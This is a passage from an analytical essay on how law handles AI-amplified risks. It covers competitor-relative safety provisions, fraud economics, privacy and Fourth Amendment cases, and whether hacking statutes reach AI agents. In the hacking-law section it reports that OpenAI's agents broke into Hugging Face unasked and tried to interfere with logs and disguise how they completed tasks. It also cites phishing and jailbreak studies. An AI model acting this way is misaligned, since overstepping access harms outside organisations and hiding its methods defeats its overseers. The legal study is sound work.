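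*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined provisions of this second kind. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework was among the more explicit. It allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI said publicly that it was doing so, and that it stayed more protective than the rival.

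Williams and colleagues argue that when a terrorist can already get help from another company's model, restricting one's own achieves little only under certain conditions. The terrorist has to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing more from using both than from using one. The reasoning, though intuitive, fits accidents even less well. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same puts its own users at risk too, and they are no safer because the first one already existed.

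*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues more bluntly that a developer can always shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The post says that having several developers makes this worse, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month add about 10% between them. A commenter replied that risks don't simply add up. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having built it unsafely. The total risk is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

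The commenter's arithmetic is right, and it seems to weaken the case for the measure. The three developers are identical, so each could truthfully report that it adds less than three points to the risk from the other two. Their reports would add up to less than nine points, while the total risk is nearly ninety. When each of several actors could cause a disaster alone, each actor's marginal risk can be small even though the total is enormous.

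Courts have dealt with this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine can argue that he would have fallen ill without it. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because none would be liable under the usual test of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Courts might apply the same reasoning against a company that relaxes a safeguard because a competitor has none, and the company's earlier precautions would show that it had foreseen the danger.

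Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. A regulator who wants to know what banning one model would achieve has to ask what people could do without it. But to judge whether bank customers are adequately protected, the regulator needs to know the total risk, since a victim loses the same savings whichever model made the fraud possible.

### When a fall in cost creates new targets

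Even a good estimate of the total can hide a change in who is at risk. A threshold effect is a change of amount, such as a fall in cost, that makes an activity worthwhile or a safeguard useless where it was not before. The simplest version concerns an offender deciding whether to make an attempt. Let *p* be the probability that the attempt succeeds, *V* the gain if it does, and *c* the cost of trying. On average the attempt brings in *pV*, so it pays when

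*pV* > *c*

and the smallest target worth the trouble is *V* = *c*/*p*.

Suppose one in a thousand tailored fraud letters succeeds. If each letter costs $4 of somebody's time, the fraudster needs victims who can lose at least $4,000 to break even. If a language model cuts the cost to $0.04, the minimum falls to $40. A pensioner with $900 in the bank then becomes worth targeting, even though the lie and the offence are the same as before.

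The number of new victims depends on how many people fall between the two limits. In a town where 2,000 residents could lose at least $4,000 and 50,000 could lose at least $40, a hundredfold fall in cost makes 25 times as many people worth targeting. Even if the cheap letters were worse written and fooled only half as many people, the limit would be $80, still a fiftieth of what it was.

Costs that AI does not reduce matter more. Suppose the fraudster also pays $50 to move the money each time he succeeds. An attempt pays only if *p*(*V* − 50) > *c*, and the limit falls from $4,050 to $90. If moving the money cost $4,000, the limit would fall only from $8,000 to $4,040, and the pensioner would still be safe. A threshold effect therefore depends on whether AI has lowered the costs that kept the offender away, and finding that out requires measuring actual scams.

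*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies the same economics to attacks on software. Attackers have tended either to spend heavily on one valuable target, such as a bank, or to look for a flaw in a product that millions of people use. Programs with a few hundred users were easier to break into but offered too little gain. For example, if a program has 500 users, each worth $10 to an attacker, a flaw in it can earn at most $5,000. Nobody would pay a specialist $20,000 to look for one, but the search becomes attractive if it costs $200. The program's makers may never have spent much on security, and they had little reason to while searches were expensive.

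### The half-cent theft

Decades before language models, Maner described a theft that depends on the same arithmetic. A bank's programmer writes code that moves half a cent each month from each of 100,000 accounts into his own. After a year he has $6,000. A clerk with a pen could have made the same transfers, but each would have taken time worth far more than half a cent. The theft is profitable because the code makes each transfer at almost no cost.

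The programmer has taken $6,000 from the bank's customers, so Maner goes too far in concluding that this seems to be "a kind of stealing that requires no taking" because no customer loses a sum worth worrying about. His better observation is that account holders wouldn't notice the amounts. Each customer loses six cents a year, which hardly anyone would report to the police. The law of theft needs no amendment here, but enforcing it normally depends on victims complaining, and these victims won't. The bank can see the whole sum, so it has to do the checking.

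Privacy law has more trouble with small harms, because it often has no equivalent of the bank's total. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that the law has few ways to describe the size of a privacy harm. Lawmakers and judges mostly ask whether an intrusion crosses a threshold, and a technology that people merely find "creepy" does not. A person could experience hundreds of such intrusions without having a legal case.

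### When offences outgrow enforcement

More offences can also weaken deterrence even if the police work as hard as before. Suppose the police can investigate 1,000 offences a year. If 10,000 are committed, each has a 10% chance of being investigated. If cheap AI tools raise the number to 1,000,000, the chance falls to 0.1%.

If every investigation ended in a $20,000 fine, the expected penalty per offence would drop from $2,000 to $20. A rational offender treats that penalty as a cost, so the rise in crime makes each offence cheaper and may attract still more offenders. To restore the old expected penalty without more investigations, a legislature would have to raise the fine to $2 million, which few offenders could pay.

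The example assumes that each offence has a different offender. If 500 gangs committed the million offences, 1,000 investigations could cover every gang twice. The number of offences is therefore a poor guide to deterrence without an estimate of how many people are responsible. AI could lower that number by letting one gang do the work of hundreds, or raise it by letting hundreds of amateurs start.

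### How the law has treated scale

American courts have sometimes treated a large enough change in amount as a change in kind. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's rap sheet, or criminal record, under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The FBI compiled rap sheets on millions of people. The committee recounts that the FBI had released those of Medico's brothers after they died, but the bureau refused to release his.

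Much of the information in a rap sheet was already public. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* notes that the correspondent could have obtained arrest information at local courthouses. The Supreme Court still sided with the FBI. Records scattered across many courthouses gave a person "practical obscurity" because hardly anyone would gather them, and a single compiled file would remove that obscurity.

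The ruling is narrower than the phrase suggests. As the Society of American Archivists summarises it, the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in the act, and its reasoning covers records about private citizens that the government holds as a compilation, not records that show what the government itself is doing. The ruling does not stop a private company from sending people to the courthouses and compiling the same file. For a long time the main obstacle was the expense, and an AI agent that can search thousands of online court records in an afternoon removes much of it.

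Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) gives a general account of such safeguards. Law is only one of the things that keep people from doing harm. People build some barriers deliberately, such as fences to keep out trespassers. Other barriers exist only because something happens to be difficult, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. For instance, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because passers-by cannot see through it, so no law against doing so was necessary.

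These barriers provide some of the protection that legal rights would, but they are easy to overlook because no statute mentions them. They can also disappear suddenly. A cheap new scanner can end the privacy of bags without the deliberate vote that repealing a privacy law requires. Surden proposes that when a technology removes such a barrier, lawmakers should ask whether society had been relying on it in place of a law and, if so, whether to pass one. In Moor's terms, the policy vacuum already existed but was hidden by the expense.

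It can be hard to tell whether society relied on a barrier or merely happened to have it. Nobody in 1950 debated whether strangers should be able to collect a person's court records from every county, so there is no decision to consult. Surden also recognises that such barriers stop harmless and useful acts as well as harmful ones. The price of a lawyer's letter once deterred cranks, but also tenants with good claims against their landlords, and a chatbot now helps both. He therefore recommends that a replacement rule target only the unwanted conduct. In the fraud example, a tax on all letters would be a crude way to protect the pensioner from lies, because it would also deter honest letters.

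In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court dealt with another practical limit that technology had removed. Police had obtained a suspect's past locations from his mobile-phone company. They had always been free to follow a suspect through public streets, but doing so for weeks took so many officers that it was rarely done. Phone records let them reconstruct the same movements with little effort, even for a period before they suspected him. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), the Court held that collecting as little as seven days of this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Police would generally need a warrant.

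In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Orin Kerr had already described a pattern that fits this decision. He argues that courts try to restore the earlier balance by tightening the rules when a new technology gives the police much more power and loosening them when it helps criminals. In 1925 the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant, since a suspect could drive away while an officer looked for a judge. In 2001 it required a warrant for heat sensors that detect activity inside a home. Novelty alone doesn't explain these decisions well, because the Court moved in opposite directions.

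Kerr's theory also has a baseline problem, because courts must decide which earlier balance to restore and how much police power counts as a departure from it. Under *Carpenter*, courts could set that threshold by the amount of data, so that a week's worth exceeds it but an hour's worth perhaps does not.

In June 2026 the Court declined to draw such a line. The police in *Chatrie v. United States* had asked Google for data on phones within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of a robbery, and eventually received about two hours of one man's location data. The government argued that two hours was very different from the longer periods in *Carpenter*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that the majority replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that it saw no precedent for applying the amendment only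 when police conduct "goes too far". Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Scholars Weigh In On the Supreme Court’s Consequential Term* reports that Kerr has highlighted how unexpectedly broad the ruling was.

*Chatrie* weakens the reading of *Carpenter* as a rule about quantity, but together the two cases suggest how scale can influence the law. The ability to track almost anyone cheaply helped persuade the Court to protect location records, and that protection then covered small requests as well as large ones. Such a rule is easier for police to follow than one that depends on counting hours, but it also restricts some requests that nobody would have objected to on their own.

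These cases concern the government, and their lessons apply only partly to fraudsters and AI companies. Judges can reinterpret a broad constitutional phrase such as "unreasonable searches" as circumstances change, but they have much less freedom to extend a criminal offence to conduct it did not cover before, because people are entitled to know in advance what is a crime. When a latent barrier to private wrongdoing disappears, it is therefore mainly up to legislatures to replace it.

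### Would more investigators be enough?

One objection is that none of this requires new law. Fraud is already a crime, so if there is more of it, the government should hire more investigators.

Often that is right. If offences rise from 10,000 to 13,000, another 300 investigations restore the 10% chance of being caught. Hiring can also work after a much larger rise if a few gangs commit most of the offences and the police can reach them. Investigators can use AI as well, a possibility Kapoor and colleagues raise in their fifth step. If software cuts the cost of an investigation as much as it cut the cost of the crime, the police may be able to restore the old ratio of investigations to offences without a larger budget.

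But some parts of an investigation don't get cheaper so easily. Someone still has to interview witnesses, obtain warrants and appear in court. In the larger example, restoring a 10% chance would take 100,000 investigations a year. At $2,000 each, they would cost $200 million, while the total loss would be only $40 million if the average victim lost $40. That might be justified if it deterred enough crime, but a finance ministry would probably look for something cheaper, such as requiring banks to delay suspicious payments. Kapoor and colleagues mention a grimmer case, in which AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police units that deal with them.

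More staff also achieve little when offenders live beyond the reach of the police, or when victims never notice their losses, as with the half-cent theft. They achieve nothing when every step is lawful. If a company may read each public court record, it can compile a file on every adult in the country without committing an offence that staff could investigate. Only a change in the rules or a new practical barrier would help.

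Google has created one new barrier. As Justice Alito noted in his dissent in *Chatrie*, the company now leaves users' location histories on their phones instead of keeping them on its own servers. It therefore has nothing to give police who serve the same kind of warrant today.

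## When a familiar harm raises a new legal question

Even when a harm is familiar, lawyers may be unsure whether any rule covers it. The law of war, for example, forbids attacks on civilian objects. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes how a group of experts applied this rule to cyber operations and concluded that data is not an "object", because nobody can see or touch it. On that reading, the rule forbids an army from blowing up a bank branch but not from deleting the records of everyone's savings. Losing savings is a familiar harm, but the legal question is new because the rule rests on the assumption that the things worth protecting can be touched, and computers have made that assumption false.

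### Finding the requirement that fails

To find such an assumption, a lawyer can take one rule, list everything it requires, and compare the list with the facts. Suppose a man puts tape on a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit, and the car drives into a junction and injures a cyclist. Researchers have shown that a driverless car can make this mistake. Has the man hacked the car? Hacking law requires unauthorised access to a protected computer, and the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington explains that this means breaking in by getting past a security protocol. The comparison might go like this:

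- **A protected computer.** The car's computer probably qualifies.
- **Intention.** The man meant to fool it.
- **Access without authorisation.** He never got past any security. He only changed what the camera saw.

The access requirement fails when someone puts tape on a road sign to fool a machine that reads it. When legislators wrote the requirement, anyone who wanted to make a computer misbehave normally had to get into it first, but the person with the tape doesn't need to. When an agent breaks into a company's computers although nobody told it to, the access is obvious and the difficulty is intention. A wider definition of access would therefore cover the tape case but do nothing about the agent, even though people might describe both as AI hacking that the law fails to reach.

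An unmet legal requirement does not always mean there is a gap in the law. An injured person may lack evidence, for instance because she can't find out why a model acted as it did. Access to the company's logs might solve that without any change to the rule. A requirement may also exclude a case for good reason. Criminal law, for example, often requires intention in order to spare people who cause harm by accident. And another rule may cover the same event. The man with the tape has probably committed an offence by tampering with a road sign, and the cyclist can sue him.

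### Does a new technology need its own law?

Lawyers argued about this long before AI agents existed. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals judge, compared the law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". Many cases involve people selling horses, racing them, being kicked by them or paying vets to treat them. But he argued that a course collecting those cases would teach students very little, because contract law covers the sales and injury law covers the kicks. He advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computers. He also thought lawyers' predictions about technology were likely to be wrong, which was another reason not to design special rules around them.

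This is good advice when the new facts meet the old requirements. A buyer misled by a chatbot about a used car is in much the same position as one misled by a dealer about a horse. The advice is less helpful when the facts don't meet a requirement, because the general rule then gives no answer or a bad one.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that cyberspace could teach something about law in general. One of his examples is a law against selling pornography to children. It works tolerably well in a shop, because a child has trouble passing as an adult in person. A seller on the internet of the 1990s had no easy way to tell whether a customer was a child. The law had depended on sellers being able to see their customers, which nobody had needed to write down. Lessig treats law as one of four constraints on people, along with social norms, markets and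 "architecture", which online means software. A government can therefore also act through software, for instance by encouraging browsers that signal when the user is a child. Surden's latent constraints, such as the cost of collecting court records, are similar barriers.

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo calls a technology exceptional if bringing it into the mainstream requires a "systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to reproduce the existing balance of values or, if necessary, displace it. This is a moderate exceptionalism, since most rules can stay as they are and a technology that upsets a single doctrine doesn't qualify. Calo thought robots probably would qualify because they can do physical harm, people react to them as if they were social beings, and they sometimes behave in useful ways that nobody planned. He calls this last quality emergence,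 and it complicates rules about intention and foreseeability.

Jack Balkin, another law professor, argued in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that a technology's legal importance depends on how people use it and on which features of social life that use makes prominent, so he objected to the search for its essential qualities. A language model that writes limericks raises hardly any legal questions. The same model raises questions about medical negligence if a clinic uses it to advise patients, and about computer crime if a company gives it hacking tools and a network connection.

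Balkin seems right about this, but his objection weakens Calo's list of qualities more than it weakens the definition. The definition depends on how much of the law has to change. That question makes sense whatever the technology's essence, but nobody can answer it without first going through the rules. If intention fails as a requirement in one hacking statute, the problem is local, but if it fails in the same way for fraud, trespass and harassment, the change begins to look systematic. Calling AI exceptional is therefore at best a conclusion from a review of the rules, and shouldn't be the reason for writing a new law.

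### Problems that recur

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses Easterbrook's horse to make a related point. Sorting cases by the machines in them, she says, is like preparing for a rural legal practice by reading only cases about horses. Railways, in vitro fertilisation and the internet do have something in common, though. Each let people do things they could not do before, under rules that nobody had written with those things in mind. (An electric can opener also saves time, but no law has to change for it.) She finds four problems that keep coming back, and AI has produced examples of each:

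- **The need for special rules.** People may want the state to ban, limit or encourage a new activity. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both criminal and civil law.
- **Uncertainty.** Lawyers may disagree about what an existing rule means for the new conduct. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted in August that no court had yet ruled on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to the most advanced AI models.
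- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** Hacking law probably covers too little if it misses the man with the tape. A rule that brakes must be within the driver's reach covers too much if it also applies to a car that never has a driver.
- **Obsolescence.** The reason for a rule may disappear. US truckers must stop for at least ten hours a day so that they can rest, and a truck that drives itself doesn't get tired.

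The last two can differ only in degree. The rest rule is merely too broad as long as most trucks have drivers, but it would be obsolete if none did.

Bennett Moses uses "uncertainty" to mean doubt about the legal consequences of known conduct. Clarifying a statute won't settle a disagreement between two companies about what an agent did, because that is a question of evidence.

Her account is less helpful for amplified risks. She sets aside techniques that make a product slightly faster or cheaper to manufacture because they rarely call for a direct legal response, although she accepts that many such changes together can affect society and eventually the law. Crootof and Ard give more weight to changes that make an existing activity cheaper or easier. They say legal uncertainty can arise when a once-rare activity becomes more common, and their example is the home-made gun. American federal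 law mostly regulates the sale and transfer of guns, because making one at home took more money and skill than buying one. A 3D printer removes that obstacle. Making guns at home isn't new, but rules about sales are a much weaker safeguard when people can print a gun instead of buying one.

### Does the rule apply, does it work, and who decides?

Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, using the example of a driverless car on a motorway. *Application* uncertainty is about what the law is, such as whether a speed limit written for human drivers covers this car. *Normative* uncertainty is about whether the rule still serves its aim. If the limit exists because people react slowly, it may be pointless for a car that reacts at once, but if it exists to reduce pollution, it makes as much sense as before. *Institutional* uncertainty is about who should decide. Courts can extend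 the speed limit to driverless cars but have no general power to make law. Legislatures have that power but often lack expertise, and a road-safety agency may know a lot about crashes but little about robotics.

The same questions arise for an agent that breaks into a computer unasked. Lawyers disagree about whether hacking law applies. If it doesn't, whether it should depends on whether the aim is to punish wicked people or to keep strangers out of computers. Several institutions are already trying to decide. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order, rather than money, to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A court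 can rule only on the case in front of it, while Congress could write a rule for every developer, though it may take years to agree on one.

People can seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions. If a lawyer says that hacking law does not cover the agent and a senator replies that the maker must pay, both may be right, because the lawyer is talking about how the law applies and the senator is talking about what it should achieve.

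An application uncertainty can also look like a gap or an overlap, depending on how it is described. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example in which somebody invents the houseboat in a place that has one set of rules for houses and another for boats. Either both sets of rules apply and might conflict, or neither fits. The first description supports clarifying existing law, and the second supports writing a new one. With a rogue agent, somebody who looks only at hacking law may see a gap, but may find several rules that could apply after also considering negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices. Anyone who claims that "there is no law" should therefore say which laws they have checked.

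Crootof and Ard see no need to call any technology exceptional. They argue that any technology can raise all three kinds of uncertainty as its uses and surroundings change, and that what matters is resolving the uncertainty. Debating whether a technology is exceptional encourages two shortcuts: inferring that it needs new law because something about it is unusual, or that old law is enough because nothing is. They cite a 2013 case in which the US Supreme Court dismissed concerns about DNA swabs by calling them the modern equivalent of fingerprinting, although a DNA sample can reveal far more than a fingerprint. Treating each technology as a separate subject also means that lawyers in one field keep solving problems that another field has already solved.

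This is persuasive as advice about method, but it is less useful to a legislature that has time for only one bill this year and needs to know where the uncertainties are most numerous or most dangerous. A technology that makes twenty rules uncertain deserves attention before one that makes a single rule uncertain, and Calo's definition at least captures that difference.

### Neutral words and human actors

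One popular remedy is the technology-neutral rule, which is defined by conduct or harm rather than by technology. Neutrality is a matter of degree. Crootof and Ard give the example of a park that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt other people. A ban on AK-47s is clear, but people could easily evade it by bringing a different rifle. A ban on dangerous activities would cover weapons not yet invented, but visitors would have to guess whether they could play cricket.

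Narrow rules can become outdated quickly. An American law on home recording left out music on computer hard drives, and within six years MP3 players had made it obsolete. Copyright law covers copying "by any method now known or later developed", so it did not need a new clause for every device. But broad rules also give power to the people who interpret them. When legislators write "activities that might hurt others", the police and the courts have to decide whether that includes cricket.

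A rule that applies to any technology can still make assumptions about the people using it. The rest rule for truckers covers trucks of any make or engine type, but it assumes that the driver sleeps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" intentionally gains unauthorised access, whether with a stolen password or a virus. Federal law defines "whoever" to include companies and individuals, but the definition does not mention software. This caused no difficulty when Congress passed the act in 1986, because a break-in could happen only if somebody wanted it. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Just Security applies the point to criminal law more widely, because prosecutors have traditionally looked for the operator of a technology, and a system that plans its own steps can depart from what its operator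 wanted.

Careful drafting can't remove all such assumptions. Bennett Moses argues that neutral wording may work for existing technologies but won't keep working as technology changes. That seems right, because a drafter can compare letters, faxes and e-mails and find words that fit them all, but has no reason to notice an assumption that has never been false. She prefers a legal system in which courts, agencies and law-reform bodies repair rules as problems appear. This approach suits civil law better than criminal law, where judges have less freedom to extend a rule.

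A broad rule can even delay its own amendment. Crootof and Ard observe that legislators may be slow to act when a relevant law already seems to exist, and reluctant to reopen the compromises behind it. This could happen with the hacking statute. The journalist Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that computer-security experts have long criticised the statute as too broad, but that it looks too narrow for AI agents. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told him that even an amendment might not help, because such laws are supposed to be technology neutral.

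Congress could, at least in principle, address Bailey's worry by making it an offence to recklessly release software that breaks into other people's computers. That rule would define the offence by conduct, so it would apply to a worm as well as to an AI agent. The bill from Hawley and Murphy instead names AI agents. That makes it clearer whom the bill is aimed at, but whether a system is an agent is a matter of degree, so courts would have to decide borderline cases.

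### Replacing the agent with an employee

On 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about attacks by AI agents. He said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on what had happened at OpenAI that summer, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, they would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

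In this substitution test, we replace the AI system with a human who commits the same acts and causes the same damage, then ask whether the law would assign responsibility. If the legal answer changes, some requirement must depend on the actor being human. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise concludes that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly commit a crime, but that the question becomes harder when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The test also shows that the harm was familiar, because nobody needs a new concept to see what the human did wrong.

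But the word "employee" adds facts that were not in the original reports, because an employee is a person and the law can impose duties on people. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that saying AI agents should follow the law is a bit like saying cows should, because the law currently imposes no duties on AI agents.

Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told the same hearing that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks, according to Liu. A jury would probably infer that an employee who did that knew he was in the wrong, but an agent's conduct could at most support an inference about the agent, which can't be a defendant. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, nobody at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved until the intrusion was over.

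Finally, companies generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Under American federal law, a company can also be guilty of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of his job and partly for the company's benefit. Ohm's edited report would incriminate the employee first and OpenAI only through these rules. One of the main points in dispute is whether an agent's acts should count as its developer's acts in the same way, so substituting an employee for the agent can't settle it.

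The missing guilty mind is a practical obstacle to prosecution. Justice Department policy, as Derek Johnson describes it, requires prosecutors in hacking cases to be ready to prove that, at the time of the access, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Bailey said he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson also interviewed, disagrees. He thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can plead ignorance, and that after two or three more the access is at least "knowing". OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July 2026, as Senator Blumenthal (2026) recalls in a letter to the company, so on Kajunju's argument it has had notice since then at the latest.

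Kajunju's argument works better for negligence than for hacking. A company may know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one of them is breaking into a particular computer. The law often blames people for ignoring a known danger, but the hacking statute, as Voss reads it, requires intentional access even in the versions of the offence that cover reckless or accidental damage. Calo's standard is stricter than Kajunju's. He told a reporter, in remarks that the Tech Policy Lab reproduces, that a company would have to be at least reckless, by which he meant being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Recklessness usually means only that someone consciously disregarded a serious risk. A few earlier incidents could well show that a company knew of a serious risk, but hardly that it was substantially certain of another break-in.

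Ballard Spahr are more optimistic about the existing statute. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose worm spread without further direction from him. They also cite a 2021 case in which Porsche allegedly damaged a customer's car with a remote software update. The court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent, although Porsche had not meant to cause damage. In both cases, however, the defendant deliberately sent software into other people's machines, and only the damage was unintended. The precedents would help against OpenAI only if starting the agents counts as intending the access they later gained by themselves.

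Even if the test could show what OpenAI knew, it could not show that the law ought to treat the agent like an employee. Other comparisons lead to different answers. At the same hearing, Hawley called AI agents "a product" and said that their makers should pay if a recklessly made one crashes a hospital's systems, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). One could also compare the agent to a dog, whose owner is often liable if he knew it was dangerous, or to an independent contractor, whose client is usually not liable at all. Each comparison fits some of the facts. Balkin noticed that people treat robots as substitutes for humans for some purposes and not for others, and a comparison that suits one purpose may mislead in another. Crootof and Ard therefore want lawyers who extend a rule by analogy to explain why they chose that analogy and to re-examine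 it regularly.

The choice should depend on what the rule is for. Punishing an employee expresses blame and deters other employees, but an agent can't serve a prison sentence, and the law can deter only the people who build and run it. A company can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once, which may be a reason for stricter duties than employers have now. It might equally be a reason to allow some tests that would be intolerable with human burglars, since developers need to find out what their systems will do.

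Ohm also warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking law, Roll Call reports. He thought that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might still apply to the companies, but he expected confusing case law and preferred a clearer statute. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested amending the hacking statute to let consumers sue the developers and deployers of agents that commit cyberattacks. He also asked Congress to consider strict liability for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what the company intended, so they would not need to treat the agent as an employee.

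## Fraud: an old crime at lower cost

Fraud is deception for gain, with or without AI. AI lowers the cost of each lie and lets fraudsters tailor it to the victim, tell it in more languages, and imitate other people's voices and faces. Fraud is therefore the clearest example of an amplified risk. How much AI amplifies it is much less clear, because trials of AI-written scams don't measure losses, and official loss figures don't isolate AI's effect.

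### What AI adds to a scam

Romance-baiting scams show most of these changes at once. A stranger befriends the victim by text message over weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, from trafficked workers to managers and money launderers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff spent their time finding victims and winning their trust.

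From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the conversation so far. They could now write fluently to victims in Arabic, Spanish or Cantonese. But AI had not yet made the labour cheaper, since insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than using a model to run the conversations. Gressel and colleagues expected this to change as prices fell. Until it does, the break-even formula gives little reason to expect these syndicates to pursue poorer victims, though they can already target people in more countries.

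The same researchers tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, one of them an AI agent, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partner four (18%). However, the human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. The experiment shows that an AI agent can win a stranger's trust over several days, but it is weak evidence that the agent would outperform a professional.

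In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of recipients clicked on a link in emails that AI had researched and written. Emails by human experts did equally well, and generic ones got 12%. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested older people, whom fraudsters often target. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 clicked. The trial included no human-written emails, so it can't show what AI added. Clicking also doesn't necessarily lead to losing money. One of the 12, a retired doctor of 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

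AI also makes it easier to tailor a message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with emails that language models wrote from people's public social-media posts. Depending on the model and method, 75% to 92% of the AI emails were personalised, against 8.6% of the real ones. AI judges scored the emails, so the comparison shows how well they fitted their targets, not how many targets would have paid. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that making messages cheaper does not necessarily make them more convincing, and describes earlier findings on persuasiveness as mixed.

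The evidence on voices is more worrying. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and participants did worse on average than random guessing. They often took human voices for artificial ones, so telling people to be more suspicious might mainly make them hang up on genuine callers.

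### What the loss figures show

People reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of about a million complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. AI's real share could be much larger, because many victims don't realise that a scammer used it. The share of losses that AI caused could also be smaller, because a fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct spelling might have got the money anyway. The FBI did not use the label before 2025, so the figures don't show a trend.

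The average AI-labelled complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, so it is not evidence that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Investment scams, which cause some of the largest losses, make up 19% of AI-labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Compared with all complaints of the same type, the average loss in AI-labelled complaints is 22% higher for investment scams and 24% lower for romance scams.

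British payment fraud losses rose by 4% to £1.28 billion in 2025, according to figures from the banking trade body UK Finance reported in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Losses from unauthorised payments, mostly card fraud, fell by 5% even though there were more cases. Payment Expert's *UK Finance fraud report 2026* (2026) reports a shift towards more victims and smaller sums, as one would expect if attempts had become cheaper. In Ireland, by contrast, the average fraud must have grown, because the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments barely rose.

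Press reports often claim more than the data support. Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* says that criminals' use of AI is driving the growth of fraud "in large part". That may be true, but the article gives no measurement of AI's effect. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* makes a similar claim, but also reports that authorised push payment losses were £583.2 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and slightly lower in 2025.

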